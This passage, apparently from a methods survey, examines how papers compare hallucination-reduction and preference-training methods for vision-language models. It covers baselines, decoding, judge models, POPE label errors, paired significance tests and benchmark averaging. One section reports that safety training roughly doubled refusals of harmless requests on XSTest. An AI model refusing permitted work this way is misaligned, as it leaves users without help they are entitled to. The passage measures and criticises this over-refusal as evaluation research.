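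| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Correct objects | Invented objects | Highest value of the seven versions when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 79.6 | 13.8 | never |
| M3ID | 82.2 | 15.3 | $c$ is below 0.9 |
| AFTER | 76.5 | 9.0 | $c$ is between 0.9 and 4.5 |
| CEI | 68.6 | 7.2 | $c$ is above 4.5 |

M3ID would be a reasonable choice for searching a photo library, where a false match is a small nuisance, even though it hallucinates more than the unmodified model. CEI's sparse captions would be better for an accident report, where an invented object could do real harm. Similarly, a developer may accept many needless refusals if a single harmful answer could be disastrous, but not in an assistant for everyday questions.

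Readers can make this choice only if papers report what a model loses by being more cautious. Calculating the table required recall from the same captions as well as a hallucination rate and an MMStar score. Papers should therefore report a measure of informativeness with any hallucination rate, and an over-refusal rate on a named set of harmless requests with any attack success rate. General capability scores are still necessary, because neither addition would detect a model that has become worse at reading charts.

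## Comparing methods under the same conditions

Most papers rank their own method against others, but the ranking is evidence about the methods only if the models being compared differ in no other way. The main results table of *RLAIF-V* has 20 rows, and only two models appear in it both with and without RLAIF-V training.

### RLAIF-V's main table

RLAIF-V has the model answer the same prompt several times with different random seeds. The answers share a style, so they differ mainly in content. A labeller model, LLaVA-NeXT with 34 billion parameters, then checks each claim, such as "The clock reads around 11:20", and rejects it if "no" gets a higher probability than "yes". The answer with fewer rejected claims is preferred. Yu and colleagues drop pairs with a very short preferred answer, so that preferred and rejected answers differ by less than one word in average length. They train with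 DPO on pairs from 4,000 prompts, generate new answers with the updated model, and run this cycle four times.

| Model | Size | Source of feedback | Responses with hallucinations (Object HalBench) | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7B | none | 54.5% | 33.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 with RLAIF-V | 7B | LLaVA-NeXT | 10.5% | 35.4 |
| OmniLMM | 12B | none | 19.4% | 39.7 |
| OmniLMM with RLAIF-V | 12B | OmniLMM itself | 4.5% | 40.9 |
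| RLHF-V | 13B | people | 12.2% | 33.2 |
| Silkie | 10B | GPT-4V | 27.1% | 33.6 |
| GPT-4V | not public | unknown | 13.6% | 50.4 |

The valid comparison is between LLaVA-1.5-7B before and after training. Its hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell by 44 points, and its MMStar score rose by 2.1, although a gain that small might be chance. The drop in hallucinations is probably smaller on other tasks, because the training prompts include requests to describe COCO photographs, which is also the task in Object HalBench. On MHumanEval, which adds short questions, the share of responses with a hallucination fell from 67.1% to 44.5%.

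The other rows differ in several ways at once. RLHF-V started from Muffin, which the table omits, so comparing its MMStar score of 33.2 with LLaVA-1.5's 33.3 doesn't show how much its training changed the score. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested both models and found 25.4 for Muffin and 31.0 for RLHF-V. RLHF-V therefore gained more over its base model than RLAIF-V did over its own, though some of this gain may come from fine-tuning on VQAv2, which is part of RLHF-V's training.

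Similarly, OmniLMM's 4.5% hallucination rate does not show that a model learns better from its own feedback than from a larger model's, because OmniLMM hallucinated much less than LLaVA-1.5 to begin with. The relative reduction from RLAIF-V was 77% for OmniLMM, slightly less than the 81% for LLaVA-1.5.

Yu and colleagues also ran smaller experiments that come closer to isolating the effect of the feedback. With the same amount of training data, LLaVA-1.5-7B had a hallucination rate of 20.6% when LLaVA-NeXT labelled the data and 33.0% when the weaker OmniLMM did. The rate was 37.9% with VL-Feedback, an existing dataset of preference labels from GPT-4V, but that dataset also contains different answers, so the labeller is not the only difference.

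In another experiment, training LLaVA-1.5-7B on the human corrections from RLHF-V lowered the rate only to 28.5%, whereas Muffin had reached 12.2% in the original work. RLAIF-V feedback on the same prompts brought LLaVA-1.5-7B down to 10.1%. The human annotators had corrected answers from Muffin, the first LLaVA and three other models, but none from LLaVA-1.5-7B, which makes different mistakes. A preference dataset can therefore work much better on one base model than on another, and correcting the table cannot remove that difference.

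### The same data for every method

Methods that share a base model usually still differ in their training data. The public versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that Liu and colleagues tested were trained on between 4,800 and 122,000 examples. To compare the training methods alone, the team also trained three versions with the same 21,400 prompts, learning rate and number of passes. The first used plain DPO, and the second used mDPO, which adds pairs that keep the answer and change the image. The third used the team's own method, SymMPO, which pairs similar images and trains the model to match each one with its own answer.

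| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Object HalBench, responses with hallucinations | MMHal-Bench, answers with hallucination | HallusionBench accuracy | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 56.5% | 56.2% | 41.7% | 33.3 |
| DPO | 12.9% | 49.0% | 40.2% | 33.4 |
| mDPO | 19.9% | 50.0% | 42.8% | 34.2 |
| SymMPO | 19.5% | 42.7% | 44.3% | 34.8 |

HallusionBench has 1,129 questions about visual illusions and images that contradict common knowledge. SymMPO did best on three of the four tests, but plain DPO had the lowest hallucination rate on Object HalBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that their training data, built from automatic captions, contain errors about fine visual details.

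Results from TPO, an existing method, support the idea that the data matter. TPO uses the same images and prompts with different preference pairs, and its rate on Object HalBench was 5.0%, 14.5 points lower than SymMPO's. This gap is far larger than the one between mDPO and SymMPO, but TPO's training settings also differ, so the data may not explain all of it.

### Rerun and copied baselines

Authors can run rival methods themselves or copy the results from earlier papers. Three papers report results for RLAIF-V on LLaVA-1.5-7B, but the size of its effect differs between them. One of them, *PEA-DPO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), proposes a method that trains on pairs of intact and partly masked images.

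| Source | Object HalBench, responses with hallucinations | MMHal-Bench, answers with hallucination | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 54.5% → 10.5% | 63.5% → 32.3% | 33.3 → 35.4 |
| Liu and colleagues | 56.5% → 9.9% | 56.2% → 39.6% | 33.3 → 34.6 |
| Feng and colleagues | 53.6% → 16.0% | 54% → 38% | not reported |

All three papers find that RLAIF-V greatly reduces invented objects, but on MMHal-Bench the reduction is 31 points in the original paper and only about 16 in the other two. Liu and colleagues also found that RLAIF-V lowered accuracy on HallusionBench from 41.7% to 36.8%, a loss that the original tests did not show.

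Copying a score is risky because it may come from a different setup than the new base model score. For example, RLAIF-V's table lists VCD's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench as 54.2%, nine points below the base model's 63.5%. Feng and colleagues list the same rate for VCD, rounded to 54%, but their base model also has 54%, so VCD appears to have no effect.

The paper reports using public code and checkpoints to reproduce the results of competing methods. However, its Object HalBench figures for VCD, OPERA, POVID and HA-DPO match RLAIF-V's table to the decimal, while its figure for the base model does not. The simplest explanation is that these four were copied from that table. The paper also lists RLHF-V under LLaVA-1.5-13B instead of its actual base model, Muffin.

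Capability scores vary between setups too. Feng and colleagues report that their method raised the MMStar score from 30.3 to 32.8. The other two papers report 33.3 for the unmodified model, so combining the tables would make a gain of 2.5 points look like a loss of 0.5.

Some benchmarks report measures with the same name but follow different procedures. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that Object HalBench and the standard CHAIR test use different COCO images. Object HalBench also uses GPT-3.5 to pick out the objects in a response, while the CHAIR test uses a conventional language-processing tool. *HaloProbe* (2026) reruns only one rival method, PAI, and copies results for most of the others, arguing that they all used random subsets of COCO in comparable settings. But random subsets can differ in difficulty, which matters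 when methods are only a few points apart.

Better practice takes more computing time but is not complicated. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026) reran the main preference-training methods it compares with one decoding rule and one judge, and gives results from other base models only for reference. *DreamRealm* (2026) compares methods across base models, but an appendix names each method's base model and states which training methods the team reproduced.

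### Decoding and the bias towards "yes"

The same model weights can get different scores under different decoding rules. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, whereas sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) showed that this difference, together with a bias in yes/no answers, explains much of the apparent success of contrastive decoding on POPE.

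VCD contrasts the real image $I$ with a noisy copy $I'$ and replaces the logit $z$ of each token by

$$z_{\mathrm{VCD}}=z(I)+\alpha\,\bigl(z(I)-z(I')\bigr),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The noisy image is supposed to bring out hallucinations, which the subtraction then removes. Yin and colleagues found that it mostly makes the model answer "no". On POPE's random questions about COCO images, the share of yes answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B was 39.2% with the real image and 28.2% with the noisy one. Subtracting a tendency to say "no" pushes the model towards "yes".

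Suppose the logit for "yes" is 0.4 below the logit for "no" with the real image and 1.4 below it with the noisy one. With $\alpha=1$, the difference becomes $-0.4+(-0.4+1.4)=0.6$ in favour of "yes". The probability of "yes" rises from 40% to 65%, so the answer changes from "no" to "yes" whether or not the object is in the image.

Whether this helps depends on how the model answered before. The last two columns below use the same formulas as the POPE rates for LLaVA-RLHF.

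| Questions and decoding | Accuracy | Yes answers | Present objects found | Absent objects claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO random, greedy | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76.3% | 2.1% |
| COCO random, VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85.0% | 7.8% |
| GQA adversarial, greedy | 80.9% | 54.0% | 84.9% | 23.1% |
| GQA adversarial, VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 91.3% | 35.3% |

VCD made the model answer "yes" more often. This improved accuracy on the COCO questions, where the model had said "yes" too rarely, and lowered it on the adversarial questions about GQA, another image collection, where the model already said "yes" too often. In both cases, VCD made the model say that more absent objects were present. On COCO the rate of such claims almost quadrupled while accuracy improved, so a paper that reported only accuracy would have presented an increase in hallucination as a reduction.

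To test this explanation, Yin and colleagues built two methods that do not address hallucination. One adds an instruction to answer "yes" if possible. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the two probabilities are close. On the COCO random questions, the second method beat VCD on all three models in the study, reaching 89.6% on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

The other cause appears when researchers use sampling. VCD includes a rule that discards every token less than $\beta$ times as probable as the most probable token. In one of the paper's examples, the model gives "no" 91.2% and "yes" 8.8% for a phone that is not in the image, so without the rule, sampling would produce the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the rule discards everything below 9.1%, including "yes", and the model always answers correctly, as it would under greedy decoding.

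On GQA's adversarial questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 75.1% with sampling, 76.4% with sampling and VCD, 76.3% with sampling and the discarding rule alone, and 80.9% with ordinary greedy decoding. Across the three models and three sets of GQA questions that Yin and colleagues tested, the rule alone produced between about half and just over nine tenths of VCD's gain under sampling. These results support a weaker claim than the one they make, which is that the rule accounts for nearly all of the gain.

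The choice of baseline can even reverse the result on a capability benchmark.

| Decoding | MME perception | Captions with a hallucinated object ($\mathrm{CHAIR}_S$) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1,475.1 | 21.6% |
| Greedy with VCD | 1,389.9 | 25.4% |
| Sampling | 1,282.1 | 23.2% |
| Sampling with the discarding rule only | 1,392.4 | 22.4% |
| Sampling with VCD | 1,361.7 | 25.8% |

VCD gains 80 points on MME against sampling but loses 85 against greedy decoding. It also increases hallucination in captions in both comparisons, consistent with the caption results of Fazli and colleagues. This is strong evidence against VCD but weaker evidence against decoding methods in general, because Yin and colleagues tested only three closely related methods.

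They recommend reporting how many correct answers a method turns into wrong ones, because a change in accuracy doesn't show this. Practice has been slow to change. In September 2026, *RVSD* (2026) still measured POPE gains against a sampling baseline, although it gave every method the same decoding budget. *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead tests its method and the base model under three decoding rules. On MME's four object subtasks, the method gained 55 points over the base model with greedy decoding, 50 with beam search (which follows several candidate answers at once) and 17 with sampling.

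The limit on caption length also affects hallucination scores. In *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026), 21.3% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions contained a hallucinated object when the limit was 64 tokens, 46.9% at 128 and 47.9% at 256. A method tested at 64 tokens would seem to halve hallucination against a baseline tested at 128, even if it had no effect.

### Answer format and chat format

Alignment often makes answers longer, which can look like lost capability under strict scoring. Mireku, Attah-Anyen and colleagues, in *Do Safety-Aligned Vision-Language Models Degrade Differently Under Common Image Corruptions?*, give the example of an aligned model that answers "There are two bike handles" when the reference answer is "2". Exact-match scoring counts this as wrong. The team added an instruction to answer with a single word or short phrase, which gives both models the same chance without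 changing the scorer.

The same study shows how an unsuitable base model can distort a comparison in the other direction. For Gemma-3-4B, it compared the aligned model with a version that had only been pretrained. The pretrained version scored 2% on TextVQA and the aligned model 62%. Most of the gap reflects learning to answer questions at all, because the pretrained version tends to continue the text instead of answering. To isolate the effect of preference training, both versions need the same instruction tuning, as the study's InternVL2.5 pair had. Each test had only 10 to 50 items, so these figures illustrate the problems but cannot show how large they usually are.

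A capability test can also miss the effects of safety training if it omits the chat template, which uses special markers to separate the user's turn from the model's. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained text-only models to assess a user's intent and choose whether to comply before replying. They ran the safety tests in chat format but the general capability tests as plain text for the model to continue. They note that safety training has little effect on capability scores measured without the template, because it mostly changes how the model begins its turn.

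With one version of the method, Llama-3.1-8B's average capability score changed little, from 66.3 to 66.8. In chat format, its refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.0% to 20.4% on XSTest and from 30.0% to 54.4% on a second set. The capability and refusal tests differ in content as well as format, so comparing them does not show how much the chat template alone contributed. Running the same capability questions in both formats would show this. For a model that people will use in chat, the chat-format score is the relevant one.

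### The judge model

The judge model is another condition that papers often describe too loosely. The three papers that tested RLAIF-V all used GPT-4 as the judge on MMHal-Bench, yet they report 54%, 56.2% and 63.5% for the unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B. Different GPT-4 versions or decoding settings could explain part of the spread. *AdaViP* (2025) names the exact version of its judge, GPT-4-turbo-2024-04-09, which at least lets other researchers rule out a difference in version.

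Methods can still be compared fairly after a change of judge if the new judge grades every model in the table. Liu and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the cheaper DeepSeek-V3 as the judge on HallusionBench, so their scores are comparable with one another but not with those in papers that used GPT-4.

Using one judge throughout makes a comparison consistent, but the judge may still be wrong. Yu and colleagues had people check 100 of their judge's comparisons between answers on each of two benchmarks. The people agreed with 85 on MMHal-Bench and 96 on RefoMB, the team's own benchmark, which gives the judge a description of each image averaging 706 words. Ma and colleagues compared several judges on the safety of individual answers and found only moderate agreement. A small lead under one judge may therefore disappear under another, and checking the result with a second judge takes little effort.

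### Settings chosen on the test data

Choosing a method's settings on the benchmarks used for its final evaluation inflates the reported gains, a risk that also applies to MM-RLHF. Feng and colleagues tried several weights for the image part of their loss on MMHal-Bench and AMBER, chose 0.2, and reported their main results on the same two benchmarks. They did not tune the competing methods this way, since they took those results from released models, public code or, apparently, earlier tables.

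The team selected the weight using the MMHal-Bench score and hallucination measures, without considering how much the descriptions covered. Choosing it this way can also favour caution. The final 7-billion-parameter model mentioned 46.7% of AMBER's annotated objects, down from 51.0% for the base model.

Using separate data for development and testing keeps tuning from inflating the reported scores. Yu and colleagues divided RefoMB into 99 development prompts and 261 test prompts, but their main table reports the development results to save costs. RLAIF-V raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's win rate against GPT-4V by 6.3 points on the development prompts and 2.7 points on the test prompts. For OmniLMM, the gains were 9.8 and 9.4 points, so the smaller test gain for LLaVA-1.5-7B may be due to chance rather than tuning. The test figure is still the better estimate because it is based on more prompts, none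 of which were used in development.

### A checklist

A comparison of alignment methods is fair to the extent that it meets these conditions:

- **Base model:** every method starts from the same instruction-tuned model, and the table includes that model's scores.
- **Training data:** methods share their data if the claim is about the training method. Otherwise the table gives the amount of data and the source of feedback.
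- **Baselines:** the authors rerun rival methods and mark any result that they copied.
- **Decoding:** all runs use the same decoding rule and length limit, and the baselines include greedy decoding.
- **Yes/no tests:** the paper reports the share of yes answers along with accuracy.
- **Answer format:** the prompt states the required format, and the scorer does not penalise correct answers for their wording.
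- **Chat format:** capability tests use the same template as safety tests.
- **Judge:** one named and dated version grades every model.
- **Settings:** the authors choose settings on separate data and give rival methods a similar amount of tuning.

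## Label errors, sampling error and averages across benchmarks

A comparison that meets all of these conditions can still mislead if the benchmark's answer key contains mistakes, if a small difference between two scores is due to chance, or if an average over several benchmarks depends mostly on one of them.

### RePOPE and the labels behind POPE

*RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) checked the COCO labels behind POPE for all 500 photographs in the COCO version of the test. Two people agreed on a new label of "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for each question. "Ambiguous" covered cases such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

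| Original label | Correct | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (the same questions in all three schemes) | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No", random objects | 98.4% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| "No", popular objects | 93.0% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| "No", adversarial objects | 90.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| "No", all three schemes | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Many of the wrong "yes" labels come from confusing similar things, such as a scooter with a motorcycle or parsley with broccoli. The wrong "no" labels come from objects that are easy to overlook, such as a person behind glass. Of the three "no" sets, the adversarial one has the most problems, probably because its questions are about objects that usually appear with those in the image, and such objects are more likely to be there.

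Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and scored 17 open models on the original and revised versions. The table shows five of these models, with F1 averaged over the three schemes.

| Model | Share of "yes" answers on POPE | F1, original labels | F1, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1 (1st) | 91.3 (10th) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9 (3rd) | 94.2 (1st) |
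| InternVL2.5-8B | 52.8% | 89.7 (4th) | 91.1 (12th) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7 (12th) | 94.1 (2nd) |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 87.4 (14th) | 92.9 (4th) |

The original labels favoured models that often say "yes". About 140 of the 1,500 questions labelled "yes" ask about objects that are not in the image, so a model that answered them all correctly would be marked wrong on each one. InternVL2.5-26B was marked correct on 1,402 of the 1,500, so at least about 40 of its "correct" answers were hallucinations. The 17 models scored within 4.4 points of one another, so a modest number of bad labels was enough to reorder them.

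The same bias can distort a before-and-after comparison. Two of the InternVL2.5 models also appear in versions with further preference training (MPO). This training lowered the 26-billion-parameter model's F1 by 1.3 points with the original labels and by 3.1 points with the corrected labels. The 8-billion-parameter model lost 0.3 and 0.5 points, respectively.

Many models still answer more than 90% of both kinds of question in POPE correctly after its labels are corrected, and Neuhaus and Hein recommend adding harder tests. On the random questions, relabelling nearly doubled the number of false "yes" answers counted for most models, from 60 to 111 for InternVL2.5-26B. The original labels had therefore missed about half of these errors.

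The corrected version is also unbalanced, with 1,159 "yes" and 1,615 "no" questions in its random set, so accuracy now favours models that tend to say "no". The formulas for separating missed objects from invented ones no longer apply because they require equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions, but a paper can report the two rates directly.

### Regrading old answers with the new labels

Researchers can apply the corrected labels to answers they already have. Ding and Zhang (2026) did this in November for *SpecLook*, a method that speeds up models which zoom into an image before answering. A small model chooses where to zoom, and a larger model takes over if the small one's answer is uncertain or changes after zooming. The table shows SpecLook's lead in accuracy over SpecEyes, an earlier method, with each of two larger models.

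| POPE questions | Lead with DeepEyes-7B, original → corrected labels | Lead with Thyme-RL, original → corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.4 → 0.5 | 0.4 → 0.7 |
| Popular | 1.1 → 1.0 | 0.6 → 0.8 |
| Adversarial | 1.3 → 1.6 | 1.3 → 1.8 |

With the corrected labels, SpecLook's lead on the adversarial questions grew by 0.3 and 0.5 points. These changes amount to about a dozen questions or fewer, and one of its two leads on the popular questions shrank slightly. The ranking therefore holds, but the corrections do little to strengthen it.

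The effect on individual errors is clearer. Of the answers that a faster variant of SpecLook gave on POPE without zooming in, 234 were wrong under the original labels. In 225 of these, it denied an object that the labels listed as present. The corrected labels make 137 of the 234 answers correct and remove another 41 as ambiguous, which leaves 56 errors. SpecLook is not an alignment method, but many alignment methods also make a model say "no" more often. The original POPE labels can therefore lower their scores for correctly denying that an object is there.

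### Is RLAIF-V's gain larger than chance?

RLAIF-V raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's MMStar score from 33.3 to 35.4. Yu and colleagues report no error bars, but they conclude from the MMStar results that the method improves trustworthiness "without sacrificing the performance of other tasks".

A different set of 1,500 questions would have given somewhat different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats a benchmark as a random sample from all the questions its designers could have asked. The standard error measures how much a result would typically vary from one such sample to another. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of their difference would be

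$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.333\times0.667+0.354\times0.646}{1500}}\approx 0.017,$$

or 1.7 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference, here from −1.3 to 5.5 points. On this calculation, the gain could easily be chance.

But both models answered the same questions, and most questions that are hard for one are hard for the other. Only questions on which exactly one model is correct tell us which is better. Let $b$ be the number that only the base model answers correctly and $c$ the number that only the aligned model answers correctly. Each question then contributes −1, 0 or +1 to the difference, and the standard error becomes

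$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

The published scores are enough to calculate that $c-b$ is about 31, but not to calculate $b+c$, the number of answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The table shows three possibilities.

| Answers that change correctness | $b$ | $c$ | Standard error | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
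| 10% | 60 | 91 | 0.8 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| 30% | 210 | 241 | 1.4 | −0.7 to 4.8 |
| 45% | 323 | 354 | 1.7 | −1.3 to 5.5 |

The last row, where 45% of answers differ, gives the same result as the calculation for separate samples, because that is the share expected if the two models' successes were unrelated. The gain is statistically significant at the 5% level if fewer than about 250 answers (17% of the benchmark) changed.

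McNemar's test, a standard method from 1947, uses the same information. If the models were equally good, each changed answer would be as likely to go one way as the other. With 151 changes, a split at least as uneven as 91 to 60 would happen by chance about 1.5% of the time. With 451 changes, a split at least as uneven as 241 to 210 would happen about 16% of the time.

Figures for text-only models give some idea of how many answers usually change. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after compression, which makes them cheaper to run. Rerunning an unmodified Llama-3.1 8B changed the correctness of 1.3% of its answers, and using different hardware or software changed up to 2.8%. Compression changed between 3% and 21%, apart from one case that appeared to involve a software bug.

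RLAIF-V could plausibly fall on either side of the 17% threshold. LLaVA-1.5 scores only about eight points above guessing on MMStar, so many of its correct answers are probably lucky guesses, and even light training could change them. OmniLMM's MMStar score also rose after RLAIF-V training, by 1.2 points, which makes a real improvement somewhat more likely. Yu and colleagues could settle the statistical question by publishing $b$ and $c$, or the two models' answers to each question.

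### Related questions and repeated training

The formulas assume that the questions are independent, but many multimodal benchmarks ask several questions about one image. A model that misreads a photograph may get every question about it wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which treat each group of related questions as the unit of sampling. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

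POPE needs this correction twice, because each image has several questions and the three schemes share their images and "yes" questions. Treating all 9,000 questions as independent would make the results look far more precise than they are.

Ding and Zhang avoid this by counting the images on which each method did better. Across the three benchmarks they used, SpecLook with DeepEyes-7B answered more questions correctly than SpecEyes on 157 images and fewer on 64. If the methods were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a billion comparisons.

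These intervals describe two particular trained models. Retraining with another random seed produces a slightly different model, which adds variation beyond the sampling error. For SafeRI, the standard deviation of general capability across seeds is 0.59 points, which is larger than many of the losses that papers report.

Generating several answers per question also reduces the noise in tests that sample free-form answers. In one of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question from each model instead of one lowered the smallest difference the test could reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature just to steady the results, because that changes the behaviour being tested.

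### Why "no significant loss" does not mean "no loss"

Alignment researchers often want to show that capability did not fall. Finding no statistically significant loss does not show this, because a real loss can go undetected if the benchmark has too few questions.

Suppose an aligned model scores half a point below its base model on 1,500 questions, and 20% of the answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The standard error of the difference is 1.2 points, and the 95% interval runs from −2.8 to 1.8. The loss is not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a loss of nearly three points. *Certifying Compressed Language Models (2026)*, which examines claims that compression leaves text-only models unharmed, describes such results as often "just an absence of resolution".

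The resolution depends on the number of questions $n$ and the share $f$ of answers that change correctness. For right-or-wrong answers, Miller's formula for the smallest difference that a test will detect 80% of the time is approximately

$$\delta\approx(1.96+0.84)\sqrt{\frac{f}{n}}.$$

| Benchmark | Questions | Smallest reliable difference if 10% change | If 30% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench | 96 | 9.0 points | 15.7 points |
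| MMStar | 1,500 | 2.3 points | 4.0 points |
| MMBench | 2,974 | 1.6 points | 2.8 points |

Most capability changes in alignment papers are smaller than these. "No significant loss" is therefore the likely result on a single benchmark of this size, whether or not alignment lowered accuracy by a point.

### Setting the largest acceptable loss in advance

To support a claim of "no loss", researchers need to say how small a loss has to be before it no longer matters. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers (2026)*, a guide for engineers and computer scientists, gives a short procedure:

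1. Before running the test, choose a margin $\Delta$, the largest loss that would be acceptable.
2. Calculate the 95% confidence interval for the new score minus the old one.
3. If the whole interval lies above $-\Delta$, the new model is non-inferior, meaning that any loss is smaller than the margin.
4. If the whole interval lies between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$, the two models are equivalent at that margin.

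The half-point loss in the example fails a two-point margin because its interval reaches −2.8. If 30% of answers changed, the interval for RLAIF-V's MMStar result would run from −0.7 to 4.8, which would rule out a loss of more than one point but would not prove a gain. Even under the pessimistic assumption that the answers are unrelated, the data would rule out a loss of more than two points. Yu and colleagues therefore have better evidence on this benchmark that RLAIF-V did little harm than that it helped. This is only an illustration, since nobody set a margin before the experiment.

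The margin should be chosen before the results are known, because almost any result passes if the margin is wide enough. The guide recommends basing it on a practical criterion rather than a round number. For an alignment method, the margin could be the loss in capability at which a developer would rather keep the base model, given the expected gain in safety. A developer of a document-reading assistant might accept a smaller loss on text reading than on general knowledge.

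The margin also has to suit the size of the test. The table of reliable differences gives the smallest margin that a model with no real loss would pass 80% of the time. If 20% of answers change, a two-point margin requires about 3,900 questions and a one-point margin about 15,700. *Confidence Is Not a Promise (2026)*, a study of decision models, fixed a two-point margin in advance for a similar reason. Its paired intervals extended about one point on each side, so a narrower margin would have been hard to test.

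A very large test creates the opposite problem, because differences too small to matter can be statistically significant. In *NOLLI (2026)*, a set of puzzles in English and Korean, McNemar's test showed significant differences between the two languages for four models, but these were at most 4.8 points, well within the study's ten-point margin. That margin suited the benchmark's broad difficulty levels but would be far too wide for an alignment method.

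Researchers who cannot justify a margin can report the smallest one their data would support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection (2026)* does for a different measure. In the half-point example, a one-sided 95% bound rules out losses greater than 2.4 points. Readers can then decide whether a loss of that size would be acceptable.

### One large gain in an average

Most papers summarise capability over several benchmarks, and the choice of summary can matter as much as sampling error. In *MM-RLHF*, for example, Zhang and colleagues report results on five general-knowledge benchmarks. The table shows how alignment changed each model's scores on the four that use percentages.

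| Change in score | InternVL2-1B | LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench, Chinese version | +13.19 | +0.60 | +0.18 |
| MMStar | +3.19 | +0.94 | +0.78 |
| SeedBench2-Plus | 0.00 | +0.42 | +0.48 |
| VQAv2 | −0.41 | +0.08 | +0.30 |
| Average of all four | +3.99 | +0.51 | +0.44 |
| Average of the last two benchmarks | −0.21 | +0.25 | +0.39 |

InternVL2-1B gained four points on average, but more than four fifths of that came from MMBench. Without MMBench, the average gain is 0.93 points. The MMBench gain is too large to be due to chance.

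The fifth benchmark, MME, uses points instead of percentages. InternVL2-1B's MME score rose from 1,775 to 1,815. Averaging the five raw scores gives a gain of 11.2, of which MME contributes 8.0. Yet the 40-point gain is only 1.4% of MME's 2,800-point maximum, a smaller relative change than the one on MMStar. Converting the MME scores to percentages of the maximum first gives an average gain of 3.5 percentage points.

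Even when every benchmark is scored from 0 to 100, a point on a nearly saturated test may be much harder to gain than a point on a difficult one. Instead of comparing raw points, researchers can divide each change by the spread of scores among many models, as Ren and colleagues did for their capabilities score. The result then depends on which models they include.

### How the weights decide the ranking

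An ordinary average gives every benchmark the same weight, which is also a choice. With equal weights, InternVL2-1B benefited most from alignment and LLaVA-OneVision-7B least. If only SeedBench2-Plus and VQAv2 count, the order of the three models reverses. Leaving out a benchmark gives it a weight of zero, so a paper that reported only two of the four could have shown an average change for InternVL2-1B anywhere from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 8.2, depending on which two.

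A less drastic change of weights can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a rival method raised all four of InternVL2-1B's scores by exactly 3 points. With equal weights, MM-RLHF would win by 3.99 to 3.00. But three of the benchmarks are multiple choice and only VQAv2 asks for a written answer, so one could reasonably average within each format first. MM-RLHF's gain would then be

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{13.19+3.19+0.00}{3}-0.41\right)\approx 2.5,$$

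and the rival would win. Neither set of weights is wrong. Authors can reduce the room for choice by fixing the benchmarks and weights before they see the results, and by printing every score so that readers can apply their own.

Small benchmarks also add a lot of noise to an equally weighted average. Suppose one benchmark has 100 questions, another has 3,000, and 20% of answers change on each. The equally weighted average has a standard error of 2.3 points, almost all of it from the small benchmark. Pooling the 3,100 questions reduces the error to 0.8 points, but the small benchmark then makes up only about 3% of the total. If it is the only test of reading charts, a serious loss in that skill could barely change the total.

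Kübler and colleagues therefore use three tests together. The first pools all the questions and works best when a loss affects many tasks. The second takes the most significant drop on any single task and corrects for having checked several. The third, Fisher's method, combines the evidence from separate tests of each task.

The three tests gave different results for a version of Llama-3.1 8B with weights compressed to eight bits. Its pooled accuracy fell by 0.11 points, and a drop that large would occur by chance about 21% of the time. The test for the largest single drop gave a probability of 1.4%, and Fisher's method gave 1.3%. Running three tests raises the risk of a false alarm to at most 15% if each uses a 5% threshold. That risk is acceptable when the aim is to find hidden damage, and rerunning the suspicious benchmark with more questions can show whether the alarm was false.
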